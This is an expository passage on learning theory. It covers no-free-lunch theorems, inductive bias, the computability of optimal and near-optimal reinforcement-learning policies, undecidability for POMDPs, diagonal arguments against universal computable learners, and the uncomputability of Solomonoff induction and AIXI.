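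Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, illustrate the theorems with someone who predicts each morning whether the breakfast oatmeal will be tasty, based only on previous mornings. Over three days there are eight possible histories. There are 128 ways of predicting, because the predictor may face any of seven records of past mornings (one covering no days, two covering one day and four covering two days) and can make either prediction for each. Every way of predicting makes no errors in one history, one error in three histories, two errors in another three and three errors in the last. The average error across the eight histories is therefore always 1/2, so someone who expects tomorrow to be like today does as well on average as someone who expects the opposite.

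A version in a standard textbook by Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David does not average over tasks. For any learner that sees at most half of the possible inputs, there is a task on which its expected error is at least 1/4, although another learner does the task perfectly. That other learner can ignore its data and always give the answers that are right for this task, like the one-line programs that print the correct policy for a single environment. The theorem depends on allowing inputs to be spread evenly over a large space. *Overfitting has a limitation* (2025) shows that it no longer holds as stated once we know that the inputs are concentrated on a small part of that space.

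Sterkenburg and Grünwald think the lesson worth keeping is the weaker one, that no rule taking only data as input performs well in every case where at least one such rule does. They add that some rules can still be better than others, even if none is best, and cite results by Gordon Belot in which, for every predictor, another does well in all the same cases and in further ones too.

Any rule that predicts from data alone must therefore have an inductive bias, meaning assumptions that make it do well in some environments and badly in others. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives a small example in arithmetic modulo 19, where only the remainder after division by 19 counts. An unknown function takes 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11, and we want to predict its value at 0. The obvious guess, f(x) = x, gives 0, but f(x) = x + (x − 4)(x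 − 8)(x − 11) also fits all three observations and gives 9. About 288 quintillion functions fit the data, and they are split equally among the 19 possible answers.

Ebtekar and colleagues show, by the same counting, that experience with earlier problems cannot justify the obvious guess either. We can number the problems and treat the whole series as one large function that maps each problem's number to its complete solution. However many problems we have solved, the possible series that fit them are split evenly among all possible solutions to the next one. A learner can acquire new biases from experience, but only if it starts with some bias about how one problem relates to another.

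### The dispute over the uniform average

The main objection to the original theorems is that almost every problem in a uniform average is random noise. Weighting every function equally is the same as choosing the value at each point by a separate roll of a die, so the values at some points carry no information about the rest, and all learners do equally badly. Sterkenburg and Grünwald quote a 1995 paper by Rao and colleagues, which describes this as a universe "in which learning is impossible".

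We can make the objection precise with Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that prints a given string. Short programs are scarce, so fewer than one in 500,000 strings of a given length have a program at least 20 bits shorter than the string itself. Almost all functions, written out as tables of values, therefore have no pattern that would make them much shorter to describe, and these functions dominate the uniform average.

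Wolpert has replied that he never claimed all algorithms do equally well in practice. He asked what we can prove about them without assumptions about the world. He also argues that critics who prefer another weighting need a reason for it, since for every weighting that favours one algorithm there is another that favours its rival. Averaged over the weightings, the algorithms again perform equally well.

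Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that averaging over weightings raises the same worry, because that average needs a weighting too. In worlds A and B, the right first action leads to heaven and the wrong one to hell. If world A has weight w, always taking action a is worth w on average, and always taking action b is worth 1 − w. Averaging over w makes these equal only if we assume that the average of w is exactly 1/2. Sterkenburg and Grünwald conclude that Wolpert needs to justify his uniform weighting, and they doubt that it makes sense to speak of nature drawing problems from a distribution at all. This seems right as a reply to the claim that all algorithms are equivalent, but it doesn't affect Wolpert's more modest point that nobody can prove, without assumptions, that the world has patterns to learn.

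One of his examples compares cross-validation, which picks the model that does best on examples held back from training, with "anti-cross-validation", which picks the worst. The two are equally good under the uniform average, but they reach it in very different ways. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) considers a choice among 100 million models using 20,000 held-back examples. The chosen model's error on new examples from the same source has a more than 99% chance of being within 3.4 percentage points of its error on the held-back ones.

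This guarantee holds whatever the true function is. If the function is pure noise, every model is wrong about half the time, so the choice between them matters little. When there are far more possible inputs than examples, cross-validation's expected error rate is at most a few percentage points higher than its opposite's, but it can be almost 100 points lower. The averages are equal because tiny losses on an enormous number of patternless problems cancel out large wins on the few that have a pattern. Anyone who cares about problems with patterns has good reason to prefer cross-validation.

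### Giving simple problems more weight

If a uniform average gives too much weight to noise, we can give more weight to simple functions instead. Everitt and colleagues halve a function's weight for every extra bit in the shortest program that computes it, and prove that algorithms then differ in average performance if the search space is large enough.

The proof uses needle-in-a-haystack functions, which are 1 at a single point and 0 everywhere else. With a million points, a program that puts the needle at the first point is very short, but most other positions take nearly 20 bits to specify. Functions with needles at easily described positions therefore have much more weight than the others. All these functions are shuffles of each other, and Igel and Toussaint's condition requires such functions to have equal weight, so the algorithms can't all perform equally well.

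The advantage is limited. Hard-to-describe positions are so numerous that together they keep a fixed share of the total weight, however large the search space. When the needle is in one of these positions, an evaluation that returns 0 rules out one point and gives no hint about the others. Everitt and colleagues prove that the expected number of evaluations needed to find the maximum grows in proportion to the size of the search space, even for an algorithm that no computer could run. They also caution against pessimism, because the constant in this bound may be tiny. Their bound for computable algorithms has a constant of around 2⁻¹⁰⁰ when the algorithm's description is 100 bits long, which leaves room for large differences in how well algorithms perform in practice.

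An environment's simplicity helps more with prediction than with search. Suppose a lock gives a reward for one exact sequence of 20 presses of left or right. Its description takes little more than 20 bits, and anyone who predicts "no reward" for every sequence will be wrong about only one in 1,048,576. But if the code was chosen at random, a policy optimisation algorithm needs over half a million attempts on average to find it, whatever order it tries the sequences in, because each failure rules out only one sequence.

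For prediction, Goldblum and colleagues argue that real data are mostly simple and that neural networks are biased towards simple patterns, so one kind of network can do well in many fields. In one experiment, they arranged tables of data, on subjects such as advertising clicks and flight delays, into images and used these to train networks designed for photographs. Neighbouring pixels in the images were unrelated, but the networks still predicted well. A mathematical bound based on how far the trained networks could be compressed accounted for most of this success. In another experiment, the language model GPT-3 gave exponentially lower probabilities to number sequences that needed longer formulas. Even untrained GPT-2 models with random weights tended to produce simple repeating sequences.

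Goldblum and colleagues conclude that the no-free-lunch theorems "should play no part" in debates about how much bias to build into a model. Their experiments support this for the kinds of data they used. However, people rarely publish a dataset in which they found nothing to predict, so public datasets probably make the world look more orderly than it is.

Ebtekar and colleagues do not dispute the findings, but they ask, "low complexity relative to what, and why?" The length of a description depends on the language, and a language with a short name for x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11) would make that polynomial as simple as x. They add that arguing from past success also requires an assumption about how past problems relate to new ones. Their answer builds on Solomonoff induction, a prediction method that weighs all semicomputable hypotheses. No program can carry it out exactly.

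### Justified relative to what?

Sterkenburg and Grünwald's solution is to justify a method relative to a model instead of in every possible world. They point out that many standard methods take two inputs, the data and a model, which is a set of hypotheses or a prior that the user supplies. The model contains the assumptions, and the method is justified if it does as well as possible given whichever model it receives.

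In the drug trial, the model is the assumption that the drug works above some threshold. We can find the lowest dose that works in at most four tests by testing a dose near the middle and then repeatedly halving the remaining range. No method can guarantee to find it in three, because three yes-or-no results distinguish only eight cases and there are eleven. So halving is optimal relative to the threshold assumption. If the drug works only at moderate doses, halving may give the wrong answer because the assumption is false.

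Sterkenburg and Grünwald connect this to an error that the philosopher Elliott Sober identified in David Hume's argument against induction. Every inference from experience needs some assumption, but it doesn't follow that they all need the same one, such as the uniformity of nature. The argument about policy optimisation contains a similar error, because it infers from there being an optimal policy for each environment that one algorithm can find them all.

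One obvious worry is that the assumptions need justifying too, and that their justification will rest on further assumptions. Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept that a local view of induction doesn't end this regress, but they think it is closer to how people argue about evidence. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) likewise defends learning methods relative to a model and denies that any model has an absolute justification. Leike's dogmatic prior shows how badly an agent can do while being optimal relative to its assumptions.

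Universal guarantees, or "free lunches", may still exist for weak enough notions of success, as Sterkenburg (2026) notes in *Solomonoff Induction*. The long-run guarantee for Inq, the randomised learner, is one example, though it still assumes that the environment is computable.

### Solving every problem slowly

In Wolpert and Macready's setting, an algorithm that evaluates every point and returns the best one solves every problem. It needs three evaluations for the eight functions, and it finds an optimal policy in any finite set of policies whose values we can measure exactly. The theorem therefore can't refute the claim that a single algorithm finds the optimum in every case. It rules out an algorithm that needs fewer evaluations than other algorithms when we average uniformly over all functions.

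The no-free-lunch theorems limit only an algorithm's average speed across all possible functions. An algorithm could be far faster than blind search on every problem anyone will ever want to solve and still have the same average speed, because it is slightly slower on patternless functions that never arise in practice. Whether such an algorithm exists depends on what real problems have in common, which is an empirical question that we can't settle from the theorems.

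The optimisation theorem also implies nothing about what programs can compute. Each function in it is a finite table, which a program can store. The counting argument doesn't depend on how an algorithm chooses its next point, so even an algorithm that could solve the halting problem would find a 1 in six of the eight functions.

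## Can the optimal policy be computed when the environment is known?

The limits on learners come from not knowing which environment they are in. Leike separates learning from planning, in which the algorithm is given the true environment and only has to find a good policy for it. Suppose the algorithm receives the environment as a program that computes the probability of each next observation and reward from the history so far, and has no time limit. Whether it can find an optimal policy then depends on how we add up rewards and whether the policy must be exactly optimal or only nearly optimal.

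### One choice under two criteria

We can adapt the earlier halting game, where the agent waited or took half a point, so that rewards can continue forever. For any program P, the agent permanently chooses one of two actions on the first day. Action α gives a reward of 1/2 every day. Action β gives 0 every day until P halts, and 1 every day after that. The environment runs P one step a day, so it is computable whether or not P halts.

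If value means long-run average reward, even a rough approximation to the optimal policy is uncomputable. The days before P halts don't affect this average, however many there are. Action β is therefore worth 1 if P halts and 0 if it doesn't, while α is worth 1/2 in both cases, so the wrong choice is always worth 1/2 less than the right one. An algorithm that always picked an action within 0.4 of the best would solve the halting problem. Randomising doesn't help, because an algorithm that always came within 0.2 of the best value would have to choose β with a probability above 1/2 exactly when P halts.

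Now suppose that rewards are discounted by a factor of 0.99, with values rescaled so that a reward of 1 every day is worth 1. Action α is still worth 1/2. If P halts after T steps, β gives no reward for T days and a reward of 1 every day after that, so it is worth 0.99ᵀ. This is about 0.505 when T is 68 and just under 0.5 when T is 69. The algorithm can therefore run P for 68 steps, choose β if P has halted, and choose α otherwise, because α is better even if P halts later.

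The algorithm has to run P for longer when the agent is more patient. With a discount factor of 0.9999, it needs 6,931 steps, but this number can still be calculated in advance. If the agent maximises average reward instead, no finite number of steps is enough.

Discounting is easier to compute with, but it doesn't suit every problem. A system that makes thousands of small decisions a day, with no planned end date, may have no natural discount factor, in which case average reward is a more sensible measure of its performance.

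### Searching every plan

The same method works more generally. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, prove that every known computable environment has a computable ε-optimal policy, given computable discounting, bounded rewards and finitely many actions and percepts.

The algorithm looks far enough ahead that later rewards hardly matter, then searches every possibility up to that point. With a discount factor of 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, everything after the first 459 days is worth less than 0.01. The algorithm lists every history of that length and works backwards. On the last day, it finds the best action after each history. On each earlier day, it adds each action's expected reward to the discounted value of what can follow, and again picks the best action. The resulting plan is within 0.01 of the best attainable value.

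An agent that keeps acting after day 459 can search again every morning. Each search must then be more accurate than the overall target, because daily errors add up. At this discount factor, if each day's choice loses at most 0.0001 of value, the total loss is at most 0.01.

A single program can therefore approximately solve any computable environment. Given the environment's description, a discount factor and a positive ε, it can act within ε of the best possible value. Leike and Hutter remark that chess and Go become trivial for this reason if computing power is unlimited. The solver works only if the environment's program always produces another percept. If that program runs forever without producing one, the search never finishes, and no general test can detect this because such a test would solve the halting problem.

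The computation required is enormous. With two actions and two percepts a day, there are 4⁴⁵⁹ histories of 459 days, or about 2 × 10²⁷⁶. A computer a million times faster could search only about ten days further ahead.

Planning in an MDP takes much less computation, because all histories that end in the same state have the same future. For the workshop machine, the algorithm needs only two values for each day, one for a good machine and one for a worn one, or 918 values over 459 days. *Complexity of Probabilistic Planning under Average Rewards* reports that algorithms can construct policies for many types of MDP in polynomial time if the description lists every state. It also reports that Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis showed in 1987 that deciding whether a good enough policy exists is P-complete, which means that a computer can solve the problem in polynomial time and that it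 is at least as hard as any other problem of that kind.

"Polynomial" here means polynomial in the length of the full list of states, which can be much longer than a sensible description of the environment. For example, fifty workshop machines that share one repair crew, each either working or broken, have 2⁵⁰ joint states, more than 10¹⁵, although the rules would fit on a page.

If the agent can't see the state, two histories that end in the same state may give it different information, so the algorithm can't treat them alike. Even over a limited number of days, deciding whether some policy in a POMDP exceeds a given value is PSPACE-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. Exhaustive search needs only polynomial memory, because it can work through the histories one at a time, but it takes exponential time. Most computer scientists doubt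 that a polynomial-time method exists. Leike and Hutter note that the problem is just as hard when the agent's actions only gather information and never change the hidden state.

### Exactly optimal policies

Discounting makes near-optimal policies computable, but not exactly optimal ones. For any program e, consider an environment where the agent again makes a final choice between α and β. The environment then runs e on e's own source code, one step a day. If e halts with output 0, α gives a reward of 1 every day from then on and β gives 0. If e outputs 1, the rewards are swapped. If e never halts or outputs anything else, both actions are worth 0, so either is optimal.

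Suppose a program R could always pick an optimal action when given the text of e. We could then write a program D that runs R on any text it is given, and outputs 1 if R picks α and 0 if R picks β. Consider the environment built from D. If R picks α there, D outputs 1 on its own text, so only β is rewarded. If R picks β, D outputs 0, so only α is rewarded. R picks a wrong action in both cases, so R can't exist.

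This is another diagonal argument, but R's task was easier than solving the halting problem. R only had to separate the programs that output 0 on their own text from those that output 1, and it could give either answer for programs that never halt. Logicians call two such sets recursively inseparable. Letting R randomise doesn't help, because an optimal policy must choose the rewarded action with probability 1, so we could compute the answer from R's probabilities.

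In the first example, discounting helped because β was the better choice only if it was worth more than the steady 1/2 from α. Here there is no such steady reward to exceed. If e halts after a billion days, the right action is worth almost nothing on the first day, but it is still worth more than the wrong one. An agent that only needs to be within 0.01 of the best value can run e for 459 steps and choose either action if e hasn't halted.

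As in the halting game, someone who already knew the answer could still supply a correct one-line program for each e. We can rule this out by combining all these environments into one. Each day, the new environment tosses a fair coin and shows the result, until the first tails. After n heads and then a tails, the agent faces the choice for program number n. Every program has some chance of coming up, so an optimal policy has to choose correctly for all of them, which no computable policy can do.

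The combined environment is a single computable environment with discounted, bounded rewards. It has an optimal policy, but no program can carry out that policy. Even someone who knew everything about the environment could at best supply an algorithm that is nearly optimal.

### Ties between actions

In a known computable environment with discounting, a program can calculate each action's value to any accuracy we choose, but it can't always determine whether two values are equal. If α is worth 0.5003 and β is worth 0.5001, an accurate enough calculation shows that α is better. If both are worth exactly the same, the program can keep refining its estimates forever without ruling out a small difference between them. The workshop machine didn't have this problem because its values were simple fractions, which we could compare exactly.

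An optimal policy is still limit-computable, because a program can start by guessing α and switch to β if it ever finds that β is strictly better. But an agent that has to act now can't know whether the program will later change its guess.

The problem disappears if a small error ε is allowed. The program calculates both values to within ε/2 and takes the action with the higher estimate. It can pick the worse action only if the two values differ by less than ε. Leike and Hutter say that determining whether two values are exactly equal "seems like a waste of resources" when a slightly worse action would do. They add that the policy remains computable if ε shrinks towards zero over time, at any computable rate. Its value approaches the optimal value in the long run, so giving up exact optimality loses little in practice.

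### Hidden states

The uncomputable examples so far all contain an arbitrary program, but planning is also undecidable for POMDPs with finitely many states, which can be described by finite tables of probabilities. In *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems*, Madani, Hanks and Condon (2003) prove that when there is no final day, no algorithm can decide, for every such POMDP and every threshold, whether some policy's value exceeds the threshold. The result holds for discounted total reward, undiscounted total reward and average reward, and it settles a question that Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis had left open.

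The complexity comes from the probabilities of the hidden states. For example, a machine might have one hidden switch, which starts in the off position, and two buttons that the agent can press. Button 0 turns the switch off with probability 1/2, and button 1 turns it on with probability 1/2. Otherwise the switch stays as it is. If the switch is on with probability p, pressing button 0 changes this probability to p/2, and pressing button 1 changes it to p/2 + 1/2.

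After the presses 1, 1, 0, the probability is 3/8, or 0.011 in binary. The digits after the point are the presses in reverse order. The probability that a two-position switch is on can therefore record a sequence of presses of any length. Planning must account for these probabilities, so planning for a machine with finitely many states can involve an unlimited amount of memory. Madani and colleagues build on an earlier undecidability result for probabilistic automata, which are finite machines of this kind that read a string of symbols.

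For discounted POMDPs, exhaustive search can calculate the best attainable value to any accuracy, but the threshold question is still undecidable, again because of ties. If the best value is 7.3 and the threshold is 7, a good enough approximation settles the question. If the best value is exactly 7, the approximations get ever closer to 7 but never show whether the true value is slightly higher. The theorem therefore does not rule out near-optimal control for discounted POMDPs.

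The result is stronger for undiscounted rewards, where Madani and colleagues show that approximation is also undecidable. Accepting a rough answer therefore doesn't help, just as it doesn't in the choice between α and β under average reward. Research on restricted classes of POMDPs continues, for example in *Approximating the Reachability Value of Posterior-Deterministic POMDPs* (2026).

### Degrees of uncomputability

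Some uncomputable problems are harder than others, and logicians rank them in the arithmetical hierarchy. A problem's place depends on how many alternations of "there is" and "for every" we need to state it in terms of facts a program can check.

- "P halts" means that there is a number of steps after which P has stopped. Problems of the form "there is" belong to the class Σ₁.
- "P never halts" means that for every number of steps, P is still running. Problems of the form "for every" belong to Π₁.
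- "P halts on every input" means that for every input, there is a number of steps after which P has stopped. This pattern gives the class Π₂, and the reverse pattern, "there is … such that for every …", gives Σ₂.

Problems with both a Σ₁ and a Π₁ form belong to Δ₁. These are the computable problems, and a program can solve each one by searching for a proof of "yes" and a proof of "no" at the same time. Problems with both a Σ₂ and a Π₂ form belong to Δ₂, which contains exactly the limit-computable problems. For Δ₃ and beyond, a program that may keep revising its guesses forever would in general also need an oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about halting.

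*On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2017) shows where optimal policies fall in this hierarchy, both for computable environments and for semicomputable ones, whose probabilities a program can only approximate from below.

| Known environment | ε-optimal policy | Exactly optimal policy |
|---|---|---|
| Computable | Computable (Δ₁) | Limit-computable (Δ₂) |
| Semicomputable | Limit-computable (Δ₂), and sometimes as hard as the halting problem | Δ₃, and sometimes as hard as deciding whether a program halts on every input |

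In each row, requiring exact optimality raises the upper limit by one level, because the policy must then detect ties between actions. The coin-toss environment shows that the limit for exact optimality in a computable environment can't be lowered to Δ₁.

Semicomputable environments are harder because they can do an unlimited amount of computing between one day and the next. Suppose α gives a reward of 1/2 every day, as before. After β, the environment runs P until it halts before producing another percept, then gives a reward of 1 every day. If P never halts, the agent receives nothing more. In the original version, the agent had to wait as long as P ran, so discounting made a late halt unimportant. Here the reward comes the next day even if P takes a trillion steps, so a near-optimal agent has to know whether P halts.

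The hardness result for exact optimality depends on how the policy breaks ties. In a simplified version of Leike and Hutter's construction, β always pays 1 a day. The environment secretly draws an input at random, and α pays 1 a day if P halts on that input and nothing otherwise. So α is worth as much as β only if P halts on every input. Computing a policy that chooses α whenever there is a tie would therefore require deciding whether P halts on every input. But a policy that always chooses β is also optimal, and it needs no computation. The construction shows that optimal policies with a fixed rule for ties can be very hard to compute, whereas the argument against R applies however R breaks ties.

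Because a semicomputable environment can end, we also have to decide how to count the rewards received before it does. Hutter's original definition of value for AIXI counted only histories that continue forever. Leike and Hutter describe a choice between an action that gives a reward of 1, after which the environment ends, and an action that gives a tiny reward, after which the environment continues without further reward. An agent that follows the original definition takes the tiny reward. The definition also makes exactly optimal policies harder to compute, with an upper bound of Δ₄ instead of Δ₃. Counting every reward the agent receives fixes both problems.

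AIXI belongs in the semicomputable row of the table, because the mixture of environments in which it acts optimally is only semicomputable. Hutter had described AIXI as limit-computable. Leike and Hutter confirm this for ε-optimal versions, but their upper bound for exact AIXI is Δ₃. They argue that any ideal of a perfect agent ought to be limit-computable, since otherwise no ordinary program can approximate it. This is a sensible minimum requirement, but it guarantees very little in practice, because the program may take longer than anyone can wait to settle on the right answer.

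### Goals without a deadline

People often state goals directly instead of as a sum of rewards. *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) studies goals written in linear temporal logic (LTL), a formal language with terms for "always", "eventually", "until" and "at the next step". Balancing a pole on a cart becomes "the pole always stays up", and driving a car out of a valley becomes "the car eventually reaches the goal". A policy's value is the probability that it achieves the goal.

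In a known finite MDP, standard methods from program verification can find the policy with the highest probability of success. In computable environments more generally, finding it can require solving the halting problem. Suppose an agent must choose between α, which reaches the goal with probability 1/2, and β, which reaches it if and only if the program P halts. Because there is no deadline for reaching the goal, the agent must know whether P ever halts to choose well.

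Yang and colleagues instead study finite MDPs whose transition probabilities the agent has to learn. They prove that a learner can guarantee that it will probably have found a near-optimal policy after finitely many interactions only for goals whose success or failure is certain to be clear within a fixed number of steps. "The light is on today and tomorrow" qualifies, but "eventually reach the goal" and "always stay safe" don't.

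Their central example amounts to a room with two doors. One leads to the goal and the other to a dead end, and each push opens a door with the same small probability p. An agent that knows the right door can keep pushing it and will reach the goal with probability 1. A learner has to find out which door is right, though it can undo any mistake by returning to the start. If p is one in a million, the chance that either door opens in 1,000 pushes is below 0.1%. If neither opens, the learner can only guess, and if it keeps pushing the wrong door forever, it will reach the dead end with probability 1. Allowing more pushes doesn't produce a guarantee, because p might be smaller still.

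The same room poses no difficulty if the discount factor is 0.99 and the agent receives a reward of 1 for every day at the goal. If p is one in a million, the agent will probably reach the goal so late that even the right door is worth only about 0.0001, so choosing the wrong door barely lowers its expected return.

*Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (2023) proves that a learner can obtain a guarantee of this kind whenever the objective is computable, meaning that a program can calculate the score of an infinite history to any requested accuracy. Such a program must stop after reading only part of the history, so the objective is continuous in Wyeth and Hutter's sense: after some point, later events hardly change the score. When there are finitely many possibilities each day, the same point works for all histories, and a program can calculate it from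 the required accuracy.

The same deadline determines how far ahead a planner must search in a known computable environment. Discounted reward meets the condition if the discount factor and the rewards are computable. Long-run average reward doesn't, because no finite stretch of a history determines its average. "Eventually reach the goal" also fails the condition. "Reach the goal within a thousand days" meets it, so exhaustive search over a thousand days can find a near-optimal policy in any known computable environment.

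## Can a computable learner succeed in every computable environment?

Inq and Thompson sampling approach optimal behaviour in every computable environment, but no computer could run either, because both weigh every computable environment against the evidence. No program could replace them, because for any learning program we can write another, only slightly longer, that serves as an environment where the learner gets no reward.

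### The adversarial environment

For any computable policy π that doesn't randomise, there is a program that computes π's next action from the history so far and always halts. The adversarial environment for π stores this program, runs it on the history each day, and compares the result with the agent's actual action. The reward is 0 as long as the two have matched every day. From the first mismatch onwards, the reward is 1 every day, whatever the agent does.

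The environment does only a finite calculation each day, so it is computable. An agent that follows π never causes a mismatch and earns 0 forever, although on any day a different action would have earned 1 a day from then on. If we rescale values so that a reward of 1 every day is worth 1, then on every day π has value 0 and the best attainable value is 1.

Experimenting doesn't help. Suppose π tries the left button for ten days and the right button for ten days, then keeps pressing whichever gave more reward, choosing left in a tie. In its adversarial environment, neither button gives any reward during the trial, so π presses left forever. This environment gives reward only to a learner that departs from π's choices, and pressing right on day 1 would have been enough to earn the full reward.

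The environment has no trap, so even after a million days of failure the agent could still earn 1 a day by doing something else. An agent can be asymptotically optimal despite having lost chances for good, but here the gap between what π earns and what it could still earn never narrows. So π isn't even weakly asymptotically optimal.

Other agents have no difficulty with the same environment. A one-line program that always presses right is optimal there.

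This argument also doesn't rule out the universal solver from the previous section, because that solver receives a description of the environment. An environment that made it fail would have to run the solver on the environment's own description and reward only actions that depart from the solver's plan. But to make its plan, the solver would have to run the environment, which would run the solver again, and so on without end. This program would never produce its first percept, so it isn't an environment.

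### Agents that toss coins

A randomised policy doesn't fix a single action, but the environment can calculate the probability of each action. If there are two actions, the environment gives a reward of 1 for the less likely action each day and 0 for the other, so the agent's chance of a reward is at most 1/2 every day.

When the probabilities have endless decimals, the environment may be unable to tell which of two nearly equal ones is lower. It can instead calculate both to within 0.001 and reward the action with the lower estimate. The agent's chance of a reward is then at most 0.501, and more accurate calculations bring this limit as close to 1/2 as we like. With ten actions, rewarding only the least likely one limits the agent's chance of a reward to about 1/10.

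A policy that repeats the environment's calculation can predict which action will be rewarded and gets a reward of 1 every day. So for every computable policy, randomised or not, there is a computable environment in which it forever falls short of the best policy by at least about half of the maximum. Inq and Thompson sampling avoid this only because they are uncomputable.

### Putnam's argument against Carnap

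The philosopher Hilary Putnam used the same idea against Rudolf Carnap in 1963. Carnap had tried to develop an inductive logic, with formal rules for how strongly evidence supports a prediction. According to *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine* (Sterkenburg, 2018), Putnam took Carnap to be aiming at a "universal learning machine" and offered a diagonal proof that there can't be one.

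The proof concerns a predictor that receives a sequence of 0s and 1s, one bit at a time, and gives a probability for each possible next bit. Sterkenburg says a universal predictor should be computable and should converge on every computable sequence, meaning that its probability for the correct next bit approaches 1. No predictor meets both conditions. For any computable predictor, we can build a sequence by always adding a bit to which the predictor gives a probability of at most 1/2. A program can do this, so the sequence is computable, but the predictor never converges on it.

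Laplace's rule of succession is a simple example. After k ones in n bits, it gives a probability of (k + 1)/(n + 2) that the next bit is 1. At the start this is 1/2, so we write a 1. The probability of another 1 is now 2/3, so we write a 0, which brings it back to 1/2. Continuing this way produces the simple pattern 101010…, but the rule's probabilities stay close to 1/2 forever. A better rule could look for alternating bits, but there would be a different sequence that it never learned.

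Prediction can also be written as an environment in which each action is a guess at the next bit and a correct guess gives a reward of 1. If the bits follow Putnam's sequence, an agent that always guesses the bit the predictor considers more likely gets no reward, except possibly when the predictor considers both bits equally likely.

A learner could get round this if someone gave it a list of all the computable sequences. It would always predict with the first sequence that fits the data, and the data would eventually rule out every wrong sequence listed before the true one. In *Mechanical Turkeys*, Belot calls this learning by enumeration. But no program can generate a complete list. From any list a program generates, we could compute a sequence that is missing from it, by making the new sequence's nth bit differ from the nth bit of the nth sequence on the list. The learner could list all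 programs instead, but some programs stop printing, so the learner might wait forever for the next bit.

Learning by enumeration even fails on some problems that other programs can solve. Suppose we know that every sequence will begin with the text of a program that generates it. A learner can read this text and run the program to predict the rest. But given any computable list of sequences, we can write a program that prints its own text and then output that differs from each sequence on the list in turn. A learner that relied on the list would keep making errors on this program's output, because each candidate it adopted would eventually be wrong.

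Belot reports that Bayesian learners do better. Whenever a program can learn to predict every sequence in some class, a computable Bayesian learner can too. However, this learner may never become confident in its correct predictions, and it can't always use a prior that includes everything known about the class.

### Solomonoff induction

Ray Solomonoff proposed a universal method of prediction in 1964, and Leonid Levin later made it rigorous. Their method uses a mixture of programs that includes those that stop printing.

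The Solomonoff probability of a string is the chance that a universal computer, one that can run any program, produces output beginning with that string when it is fed random bits as its program. A particular program of n bits comes up with probability 2⁻ⁿ, so a short program is far more likely to come up than a long one. Some programs print a string and then print nothing more, so the probabilities of the string's two possible one-bit continuations can add up to less than the probability of the string.

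These probabilities are semicomputable, because a program can approximate them from below by running more and more programs and adding the weight of each one whose output begins with the string. The mixture is itself one of the semicomputable hypotheses it mixes, so this class contains a universal member, unlike the class of computable hypotheses. The diagonal construction used against the list of computable sequences doesn't work here, because it has to contradict a bit that the program may never print.

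The method learns quickly. If a program that generates the true sequence has a weight of 1/1,024, the mixture gives any opening stretch of the sequence a probability of at least 1/1,024. This probability is the product of the probabilities the mixture gave to each correct bit in turn, so each probability of 1/2 or less at least halves the product. Ten halvings bring the product down to 1/1,024, so the mixture can give the correct bit a probability of 1/2 or less at most ten times, however long the sequence is.

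### Where diagonalisation returns

Sterkenburg points out that the probabilities of whole strings are semicomputable but the predictions are not. The predicted probability of a 1 is the probability of the data followed by a 1, divided by the probability of the data alone. Our estimates of these two probabilities can only rise, but their ratio can rise or fall. If the estimates are 0.02 and 0.04, the prediction is 0.5. If the estimate for the data alone rises to 0.08, the prediction falls to 0.25, and if the other estimate then rises to 0.07, the prediction rises to 0.875. The predictions are therefore only limit-computable, which means that our estimates converge to the true values but we never know how close they are.

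Solomonoff's predictions cannot be approximated from below. Suppose they could. Then we could write 1s until the approximation showed that the next bit would be a 1 with probability above 1/2, write a 0 instead, and repeat. The approximation would always show this eventually, because any string followed by 1s forever is computable and Solomonoff's predictor converges on every computable sequence. But the sequence we are writing would also be computable, and the predictor would be wrong about each of its infinitely many 0s, which contradicts convergence.

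Anyone who wants a prediction has to stop refining the estimates at some point. If a program decides when to stop, the procedure is a computable predictor, and Putnam's argument gives a computable sequence that this predictor never learns. If no program can decide this, no computer can carry out the procedure. Sterkenburg adds that accepting all limit-computable predictors doesn't help, because Putnam's construction still works when it is given an oracle for the halting problem. The same argument applies at every level of the arithmetical hierarchy.

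Solomonoff suggested that his method could still serve as a "gold standard" for practical systems to approximate. Sterkenburg doubts that this means much. For any computable predictor, there is a universal computer on which it counts as an approximation of Solomonoff induction, and every such approximation loses the universality that made the ideal attractive. He thinks all that remains is the advice to consider as many hypotheses as possible, and asks, "did we need all this math for that?" The error bound does add something to this advice, because it shows how little an extra hypothesis can increase the errors, but it doesn't determine which hypotheses a limited computer should try first.

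### AIXI is not a program

AIXI extends Solomonoff induction from prediction to action. It weights all semicomputable environments the way Solomonoff induction weights hypotheses, updates the weights on everything it observes, and takes the action with the highest expected discounted reward.

The adversarial environment shows that every computable agent fails in some environment. AIXI also fails in some environment, so this alone doesn't show that AIXI is uncomputable. Leike and Hutter need a further step to prove that no version of AIXI is computable, whichever universal computer determines the weights.

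Suppose some version of AIXI were computable. Its adversarial environment would also be computable, so it would have a positive weight in the mixture, say one in a million. In that environment, AIXI gets a reward of 0 every day. AIXI eventually learns to predict the rewards of the actions it takes, so the value it expects from its own policy shrinks towards zero. Every percept has matched the adversarial environment's predictions, so that environment's weight is still at least one in a million. If it is the true environment, any other action would give a reward of 1 every day from now on, so a different action is worth at least one in a million under the mixture. Once AIXI expects less than this from its own policy, the policy isn't the best one under the mixture, which contradicts the definition of AIXI.

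The ε-optimal versions are still limit-computable. Using a computable rule to stop the approximation produces a computable agent, but that agent also has an adversarial environment.

### How a bad prior affects action

Even with an oracle to do the computing, AIXI might act badly. Program lengths depend on the universal computer that runs the programs, so AIXI's prior does too. For prediction, the choice of computer makes little difference. If switching to another computer makes every program seven bits longer, each weight falls by a factor of 128, and the limit on bad predictions rises from ten to seventeen.

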